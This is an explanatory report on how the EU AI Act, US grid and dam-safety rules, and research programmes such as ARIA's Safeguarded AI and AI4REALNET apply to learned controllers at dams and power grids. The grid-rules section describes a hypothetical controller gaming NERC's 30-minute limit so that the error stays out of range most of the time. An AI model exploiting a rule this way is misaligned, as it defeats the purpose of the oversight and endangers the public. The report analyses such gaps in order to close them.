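The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, a group that includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether a learned controller falls into this category depends largely on what "safety component" means.

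The EU changed its definition of a safety component in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the old wording risked classing too many systems as high-risk. Under the new text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance, automation or convenience do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

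A gate controller that maximises electricity sales is an optimiser, but it can also flood a valley, so it seems to qualify as a safety component under the new definition. An older passage in the Act's preamble, ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, supports the opposite reading. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. A high-water alarm fits this description, but the program that runs the gates every day does not, although it can do more harm. In EU law an article outweighs a preamble, so the first reading is stronger.

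The European Commission published draft guidelines on the classification in May 2026, before the EU adopted the new definition. They include the following examples, taken from the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.

| Supply | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | A pressure sensor that uses AI; a forecast of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | A tool that predicts pipeline maintenance |
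| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that only detect problems |
| Electricity | Detection of anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts; outage warnings to a control centre; anomaly detection for an operator to check |

The electricity examples are hard to reconcile. Software that finds anomalies and supports operators' decisions appears on both sides, and the only clear difference is whether the decisions concern critical functions. An assistant that recommends switching actions to relieve overloaded lines could fall on either side.

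The reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. The Commission argues that a wrong warning creates no outage and that the tool is only one precaution among several, but this does not address missed warnings. An AI tool that failed to warn of an outage could mislead a control room, as FirstEnergy's failed alarms did in 2003.

The Commission's reasoning in the gas example could also apply to dams. It leaves the maintenance tool out of the high-risk category partly because existing safety systems keep working independently of the tool. By the same logic, a gate controller with an effective independent override might not be high-risk, because its failure alone would not endanger anyone. This gives dam owners a good reason to build the override. But if the override uses the same gauge as the controller, it is not independent, so a faulty gauge could disable both and the legal argument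 fails too.

### Whether the Act covers dams

The EU AI Act's list of infrastructure doesn't mention dams, and neither do the European Commission's examples. The Commission's nearest example, a system that links water levels to the management of locks, is listed under road traffic. A hydropower dam could come under electricity supply and a drinking-water reservoir under water supply. A dam that only holds back floods fits neither category, although its failure could kill as many people.

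According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, a further condition is that the organisation using the AI is a "critical entity", a status governments give to important operators under a separate EU directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a large power company's dam but not at a smaller owner's dam upstream. The owner doesn't have to tell the vendor its status and can instead ask for a compliant product in the purchase documents.

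The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) will not be binding even when final. According to the guidelines, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Until it does, an owner whose learned controller could cause a flood would be prudent to treat the controller as high-risk.

### Duties and dates under the Act

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage its risks, document it, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The developer must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The system must withstand errors and faults as far as possible, and the Act suggests using backups and fail-safe plans. If the system keeps learning in service, the developer must also limit the risk that its biased outputs become its training data.

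None of these duties specifies a failure rate. A developer could measure accuracy as a flood forecast's average error, which may be small even if the forecast is badly wrong in the worst flood of the century. Technical standards should eventually supply more detail, but they are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the duties. For infrastructure, the developer also checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor.

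The Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The organisation that uses the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. To meet the purpose of the stop requirement, a stop button at a dam would have to start the backup controller instead of freezing the gates, since no fixed gate position is always safe.

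The Act lets developers test a high-risk system in real conditions before selling it, for up to six months with one possible six-month extension. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions during the test. Operators cannot reverse a release of water from a dam, so shadow operation or advisory mode would fit this rule better than closed-loop control. Six months is also too short to demonstrate even a SIL 1 failure rate.

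The duties for infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026, but now start on 2 December 2027. According to McCann FitzGerald, a system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring such systems into compliance. A private dam owner could therefore install a learned controller in November 2027 and avoid these duties until such a change is made. If the owner retrains the controller every three months, a court might have to decide whether updating the network's parameters counts as a significant design change.

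*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment moved machinery, such as factory equipment, to a sectoral approach. The EU's machinery regulation will mainly govern AI that serves as a safety component of a machine, rather than the AI Act's own list of duties.

### Principles for AI in operational technology

The December 2025 principles from the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and their partners apply to AI in any operational technology (OT) system, regardless of how a law classifies it. Under these voluntary principles, owners should understand AI, decide whether a particular use in OT is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes.

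The agencies hold people responsible for safety decisions even when an AI gives the advice. They expect owners to have a way to bypass the AI and to cover its failure in their safety procedures and emergency plans. At the reservoir, staff would need a written and rehearsed procedure for running the gates if the learned controller stops working or gives bad commands.

Under the principles, testing should begin away from the live plant and continue after installation, because the model can lose accuracy as the plant or its data change, which is called model drift. The principles don't set a number of tests, a failure rate or a drift threshold, so an owner could claim to follow them after running ten simulated floods or a million.

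The agencies also favour sending data out of the OT network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. This suits an AI that only advises, because a person can read its recommendations on a separate screen. A closed-loop controller has to send commands into the network, so its owner needs the other barriers described earlier, such as a field unit that accepts commands only from the monitor.

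### Grid reliability rules

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States and most of Canada. They mostly regulate how the grid performs and what its operators must have, so they apply to learned controllers even where AI is not mentioned. A balancing authority is equally responsible whether an AI or a dispatcher mismanages generation.

Performance rules can leave loopholes for a learned controller. NERC's balancing standard, BAL-001, allows the area control error to stay outside a frequency-dependent range for up to 30 consecutive minutes. A controller trained against this rule alone could let the error stay outside the range for 30 minutes, bring it back for one and repeat, leaving it outside 97 percent of the time without a violation. The standard also scores the error over the past year, which would probably expose such behaviour. Engineers should still train the controller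 to keep the error small, and use the legal limit only as a check.

NERC's standard TOP-010 addresses the failure at FirstEnergy by requiring a separate monitor that notifies operators when their alarm-processing software has failed. This works when the software stops, but the monitor might not detect a learned alarm filter that keeps running and suppresses the wrong alarms. An owner could test for this by regularly feeding the filter a simulated emergency and checking that the alarm reaches the operators' screen.

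Another NERC standard requires certified people in real-time operating positions, so an AI can assist a dispatcher but can't hold the position. NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations sets no requirements. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, completed a technical brochure on the subject in mid-2024. It is meant to inform the professionals who run grids and discusses AI as a way to handle data overload and operators' growing mental load.

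### Dam-safety rules

FERC's *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022) revised the rules for licensed US hydropower dams after several serious incidents. It introduced two tiers of inspection by independent consultants and codified an existing expectation that certain owners have a dam safety programme and a public safety plan. The section headings in the Code of Federal Regulations' *18 CFR Part 12* include monitoring instruments, warning devices and spillway gates, but none covers control software or automatic operation. An inspector could examine a learned controller in a general review, but would have no specific test to apply.

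The rule closest to gate control covers the equipment. According to FERC's *Testing and Reporting on Spillway Gate Operations* (2020), owners must operate each spillway gate at least once a year and test the standby power under load. They must also supply notarised confirmation, and an inspector may ask to see a gate move.

This test can reveal a seized hoist or a dead generator, but not whether the controller will give the right command. A technician may even run it from a local panel that bypasses the controller. The gate at Cleveland Dam moved as programmed, so a similar test would not have revealed the fault. Even for the equipment, 30 yearly tests without a failure show only that the gate fails on no more than about 10 percent of demands, which is the upper limit for SIL 1.

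An owner could make the yearly test more useful by triggering the override to start it. A technician would raise the signal from the independent gauge to the switching level and check that the backup takes control, opens the gate at the permitted rate and alerts the operator. This would test the gauge's wiring, the monitor, the ramp limiter and the hoist together. The owner would also have to review the public safety plan, because a controller that follows electricity prices may change the river's flow at unexpected hours.

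### The planned NIST profile

NIST plans to adapt its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary method for identifying, measuring and managing AI risks in any industry, for critical infrastructure. The version Sheh and Stanley (2026) propose in *Concept Note* would cover ordinary computer systems, operational technology (OT) and industrial control. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transport among the sectors and invites their operators to help write the new version.

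The April 2026 concept note does not yet set any requirements for owners. The profile would be most useful if it specified the engineering evidence needed to support NIST's broad terms, such as the tests that would justify calling a gate controller "reliable".

### The instruments compared

The table lists what each instrument means for the owner of a learned controller.

| Instrument | Binding? | Covers learned control? | Test evidence demanded | Duties toward operators |
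|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Only if a law, regulator or contract requires it | Covers any electronic safety function, but says little about learning | Evidence that the function meets its SIL | Procedures for operation and maintenance |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Yes | Suggests methods, sets no pass mark | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | No, still in development | Yes | Not final | Not final |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for infrastructure | Yes, if it is a safety component at a critical entity | Stated accuracy and evidence of robustness, with no set failure rate | Competence, training, authority, and the means to override and stop the AI |
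| Principles for AI in OT | No | Yes | Tests away from the live plant, then monitoring for drift | Training, human decisions on safety, a way to bypass the AI |
| NERC reliability standards | Yes, in the US and most of Canada | Not by name, but its limits apply to any software | Records of the grid's performance | Certified operators, and notice when alarm software fails |
| FERC dam-safety rules | Yes, for licensed US hydropower dams | Not by name | Yearly operation of each gate and a test of standby power | Responsibilities and training under the owner's safety programme |
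| NIST infrastructure profile | No, still in development | Planned | None yet | None yet |

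## Research agendas and what they have funded

None of these instruments settles what evidence would justify trusting a learned controller. Three efforts try to define or fund research that could settle this. The US National Academies published a research agenda in 2025. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a programme that set out to prove AI systems safe before they act. The European Union and Switzerland fund AI4REALNET, which develops assistants for the people who run grids, railways and air traffic.

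| | National Academies | Safeguarded AI | AI4REALNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem put first | Machine learning and safety engineering use different methods and standards | AI produces work faster than anyone can check it | Operators face harder decisions with slow, scattered tools |
| Method | Ten directions for research | Formal models and proofs | AI assistants, tested in open simulators |
| Money | None attached | £59 million | About €4 million |
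| Period | Published in 2025 | Mid-2024 to the end of 2027 | October 2023 to March 2027 |
| Results for energy so far | None of its own | Learned control of home devices, in simulation | A prototype grid assistant, learned agents and a test protocol |

### The National Academies' ten directions

The National Academies set out a research agenda with ten directions and conclude that engineers will have to build systems safer than their learned components. They call for a new engineering discipline because machine-learning researchers mostly study components in isolation, while safety engineers expect parts they can interpret and trace.

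| Research direction | Reason |
|---|---|
| Tools to specify and collect training data | The data act as the specification, but researchers usually take them as given |
| Public benchmarks for safety-critical tasks | Few exist, and shared data sets drove progress in image recognition |
| Learning methods for changing conditions | Traditional methods assume that conditions stay the same |
| Ways to prevent or detect reliance on coincidences | A pattern without a causal basis can fail in service |
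| Explanations that work at scale | Present methods take too much labour |
| Ways to express uncertainty about complex predictions | Each new problem seems to need its own |
| Ways to calibrate that uncertainty | Engineers improvise for anything complex |
| Verification of larger networks, and new approaches to it | Tools lag far behind the networks in use |
| Tests of whole systems throughout their lives | Most tests cover only the learned component |
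| Metrics and guardrails for specific tasks | General performance scores are a poor guide to safety |

The benchmark proposal addresses a weakness of importance sampling, which works only if the engineer knows how often severe floods occur. Each benchmark would divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm each could cause. The learned component would have to keep the risk tolerable across a range of scenario frequencies.

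Suppose severe floods come somewhere between one week in 10,000 and one week in 1,000, and a dam's owner tolerates one overflow in 50,000 weeks. If the controller never fails in ordinary weeks, it may fail in one in five severe floods at the lower frequency, but only one in 50 at the higher. Under the benchmark, the controller would have to meet the one-in-50 limit. A controller that does so might keep the reservoir so low that it generates little electricity. The National Academies acknowledge this drawback and favour methods that adapt in real time or switch between several models. But a controller that changes its behaviour in service is harder to test beforehand.

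Coincidences in the training data are dangerous at a dam. If the records show operators opening the gates mostly in April, a network could learn to respond to the date instead of the inflow, and nobody would notice until a flood came in October. The National Academies note that methods for learning true causes often need controlled experiments, which may be difficult in safety-critical systems. Calibration is difficult for a similar reason. A car's prediction of a pedestrian's path can be checked within seconds, but the flood for which a dam's owner most needs a calibrated forecast may never occur.

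The agenda contains little about operators. The National Academies call the design of human-machine interaction a central challenge, but none of the ten directions is mainly about it. The closest they come is a call for data and benchmarks for software that models what its user knows.

Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, supported the study, which describes the field as of the end of 2024. The agenda can influence what others fund, but it does not commit anyone to fund anything.

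### A gatekeeper for the grid

The National Academies consider it infeasible to scale existing verification methods to large language models. Safeguarded AI avoids this problem by checking what an AI produces instead of the AI itself.

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) proposes that researchers use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper", which would let other AI agents act only within agreed limits for one application. The gatekeeper would combine a scientific model of the plant and its surroundings with mathematical proofs. One example application was balancing the electricity grid, which cost Britain £7 billion in 2022/23. If AI cut that by 1 percent, the saving would be £70 million a year, more than the programme's whole budget.

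The approach works because a proof is much easier to check than to find. For example, an AI can search for a barrier certificate, and a small trusted program can check it. If the checker is sound, even an unreliable AI cannot get a false proof accepted. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, describes one possible result as a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers all three together. These three components form the Simplex architecture, and the proof would strengthen the evidence for it.

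A system can be proved to meet a requirement that is itself wrong. Ammann mentions requirements that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. That baseline is sensible for many systems, but at a dam, doing nothing in a flood can be the worst choice. If leaving the gates shut would certainly cause an overflow, a controller that let the dam overflow in half of all severe floods would do much better than the baseline, so the owner would also need an absolute limit on the probability of harm.

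### The turn toward cybersecurity

In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting teams for the programme's machine-learning phase, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme director, explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Leading general-purpose models had exceeded his expectations for a year, so he expected them to gain most of the necessary skills without a dedicated team. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would select nobody. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work, about 30 percent of the budget, into tools for modelling and proof.

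ARIA then cancelled a planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications, the category that includes grids and power plants. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had hoped to show a safer way to deploy AI while developers might still hold back models with dangerous uses, but developers released them sooner than expected. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, adds that an early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. A new call, open until 1 July 2026, invited teams to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them.

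The tools are now meant to let many AI agents work on one large model at the same time, with a database that can reject any change that lacks a valid proof. Ammann also wants organisations to be able to pass proofs to one another, for example from a vendor to a regulator. The regulator would then need good reason to believe that the proof describes the installed version of the system. She still lists energy, transport and industrial processes as applications for when the tools mature, and leaves open whether to hold another applications call in 2027, the programme's last year.

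Dalrymple makes a good case for the change, arguing that results come faster in information technology. Testers can attack a firewall thousands of times in a day, whereas a grid operator may wait years for a serious disturbance. Infrastructure could also benefit, because his leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet. Power grids and water systems now use such connections instead of dedicated wires. The firewall might keep out intruders like those at Lake Risevatnet, though not if they had a valid password.

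But success with a firewall would be weak evidence that the same tools can certify a dam or grid controller. An engineer can define exactly which messages a firewall should let through. A proof that a dam controller is safe would have to rely on an uncertain estimate of the largest flood the river will bring, and better proof software does not improve that estimate.

### What happened to SAGEflex

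ARIA let the first round of application projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a small number of them. *ARIA SAGEflex*, a web page by the University of Oxford's power-systems laboratory (PSAL Oxford), describes one of these projects, which aims to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries in millions of homes. Controlling so many devices centrally would require too much computing and communication. Agents trained by reinforcement learning could coordinate them, but their lack of safety guarantees keeps grid companies from adopting them.

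The project planned a set of test problems, a software platform, and an extension of that platform to ARIA's gatekeeper workflow. PSAL Oxford lists two main outputs and does not connect either to the gatekeeper. One uses reinforcement learning to limit how much power processors draw in AI data centres, so that the centres can help steady the grid's frequency.

*GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) reports the other output, a training method tested on 1,000 simulated homes. Each home has a battery, a heat pump or a small generator, controlled by its own neural network. Each network uses only local information and does not communicate with the others.

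The homes' networks learn to cooperate during training. A physical model calculates the voltages across the local grid and how each home's power use affects any breach of a limit. Training adjusts each home's network accordingly and increases the penalty for breaches that persist, much as the multipliers did in Argonne's reactor study. Because the voltage calculation is slow, the method reuses each result for several adjustments, as long as the new commands stay close to the old ones.

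Training took 15 minutes on one workstation processor, three to five times faster than comparable methods that use the physical model. On new data, the trained networks had among the lowest costs and fewest breaches of the methods tested. This is a useful advance in training, but penalizing breaches makes them rarer without ruling them out, so the method doesn't provide the guarantee that SAGEflex set out to provide. Zhou and colleagues tested it only in simulation, on a standard model of a local grid with 123 connection points.

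ARIA's change of course has probably made the guarantee harder to achieve. It cancelled the machine-learning phase that would have supported the gatekeeper workflow, which also eliminated the next round of funding for physical applications. General-purpose AI may fill the technical gap, as Dalrymple expects, but the grid work would still need funding.

### AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET has a much smaller budget of €3,999,976.25, according to *AINETUS*, a presentation by the project's coordinator (Bessa, 2026). *AI-based decision-making for critical systems operations*, its entry in the EU's research database CORDIS, describes six use cases across electricity, railways and air traffic. The project focuses on the people in the control room and how software could help them decide.

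Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, set out three ways to divide the work:

- **AI-assisted human control:** the software gathers information and may suggest actions, but only the operator acts.
- **Joint decisions:** both can decide and act, and each has to know what the other is doing.
- **Full AI control:** the operator directs simple automatic functions, and can take back detailed control after a fault.

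The framework also lists four ways software can support an operator's thinking. Transparency and exploration resemble the displays and what-if tools described earlier. "Animation" means prompting operators to reflect or contribute, for example by asking whether a proposal fits what they know. "Mirroring" means showing operators patterns in their own decisions. At a dam, the software might show an operator that they usually open the gates later at night than by day.

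Leyli-abadi and colleagues apply the framework to GridOptions, which they describe as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It offers several plans for relieving overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The operator carries out the chosen plan, so GridOptions provides only AI-assisted human control.

The tool falls well short of the framework. Operators cannot enter their own plan for comparison, and the tool still needs measures of its uncertainty, robustness and reliability. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would consider more automation only after the present version has been shown to work well in these respects. Their example shows that such a tool can be introduced into a control room, but they report no measurements of whether operators make better decisions with it.

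CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports the project's official results up to September 2025. The researchers built a "hypervision" tool that shows alarms, context and AI advice on one interface, and improved the simulators for all three industries. They also trained agents for grids and railways. One trained by imitation did better than agents trained with deep reinforcement learning, though the summary gives no figures. The evaluation plan includes 12 scenarios, 62 indicators, simulated cyberattacks, and methods for measuring workload and trust.

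That plan could produce the evidence that the earlier paper by Mussi and colleagues lacked, but the summary contains no results from trials with operators. In February 2026, Bessa expected to combine the components at the French grid operator RTE in April, and the last software release was due in March 2027. One component is designed to predict when an AI agent is about to fail. If it works without too many false alarms, it could give an operator time to prepare.

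The project's 2026 grid challenge has produced clearer results, but for programs running without an operator. The entry by Krame Kadurha and colleagues, which used optimisation and simulation with no learned decision rule, ranked among the top five and had the second-best ratio of score to computing time in that group. This is a good result for grid control but an awkward one for the project, which set out to advance learning and joint decisions between operators and machines.

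### US defence and energy research

DARPA, the US defence research agency, has funded work on both proofs and systems that learn. The National Academies credit its Assured Autonomy programme with a "pivotal role" in verifying such systems, but they don't name any plant or vehicle that the programme made safer.

DARPA's older HACMS programme produced a more concrete result. According to Ammann, formally verified software held up under sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The software included seL4, the small core of an operating system. She adds that the effort needed for proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software, and ARIA hopes AI can reduce that effort. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, led HACMS, so ARIA isn't a neutral source on it. The verified software was conventional code, which makes HACMS better evidence for a verified monitor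 or firewall than for a verified neural network.

Argonne, a US Department of Energy laboratory, produced the molten-salt reactor study described earlier. The study is closer to power plant control than either DARPA programme, but it was carried out only in simulation.

### Less oversight or better oversight

The two funded programmes differ on the human operator's role. Ammann wants AI that people can trust in areas that now "require human-in-the-loop oversight at every step", while Leyli-abadi and colleagues want AI that "enhances rather than replaces human decision-making".

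Supporters of guarantees can point to the speed and scale of automated decisions. If 1,000 home devices each changed their settings every half hour, an operator who had to approve every change would get one request every 1.8 seconds. Even at a slower pace, people overlook rare errors in reliable software. A proof covers every case within its assumptions without relying on an operator to stay alert.

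Supporters of oversight can reply that plants fail when a model's assumptions are wrong. An operator may notice a wet embankment that no model includes, or improvise when two requirements conflict. If a system is designed to run without an operator, nobody may be nearby when its model is wrong.

Ammann accepts part of this. She expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, so she wants tools that help people audit them, as well as software that compares incoming data with the model while the system runs. Her approach moves much of the human work from the control room to the design office, where people have weeks to think instead of minutes. This carries the danger Bainbridge described, because auditors who have never run the plant may not know which assumptions to question.

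The Taum Sauk reservoir failure is a warning to advocates of both verification and human-machine teaming. A proof that the backup probes met their requirement would have been worthless because the requirement had not been validated, and the staff who knew about the faulty sensors did not prevent the breach.

The programmes also differ on what should justify giving software more autonomy. Safeguarded AI would require a proof, while AI4REALNET would require good performance in use. Showing a low failure rate through use takes a long time, as the rule of three shows. A proof could support a claim of a much lower failure rate, but only if its model of the plant is right, and good performance in use is one of the few ways to check the model.

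Researchers could test the disagreement by running a verified controller, and a trained crew with an AI assistant, through the same simulated emergencies, including some that break the assumptions behind the controller's proof. Neither programme has reported such a comparison. The result may well differ between a thousand home batteries, which no crew could supervise one by one, and a dam whose gates move a few times a day.

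### Little of this concerns dams

None of the projects described here controls a dam. The National Academies' table of safety-critical systems includes power grids, power plants, reactors and water treatment, but not dams. Ammann lists water and wastewater operations and energy dispatch as possible applications. Bessa names water as a critical infrastructure, though AI4REALNET's use cases cover only electricity, railways and air traffic. Hydropower companies and water agencies may fund their own research, but none of these three agendas directs money specifically to dams.

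One likely reason is that AI4REALNET could build on existing open simulators for its three industries. A shared simulator lets many teams work on the same problem and compare results. Dams are harder to standardise because each has its own river, gates and people downstream, and severe floods are too rare to provide much data.

But several of these methods would suit dams, which have few state variables and change slowly. Grid researchers have had a shared benchmark since 2019. A public benchmark for dams, of the kind the National Academies propose, could start with a few reservoirs and include faulty gauges, worn hoists, a range of flood frequencies, and limits on downstream surge.
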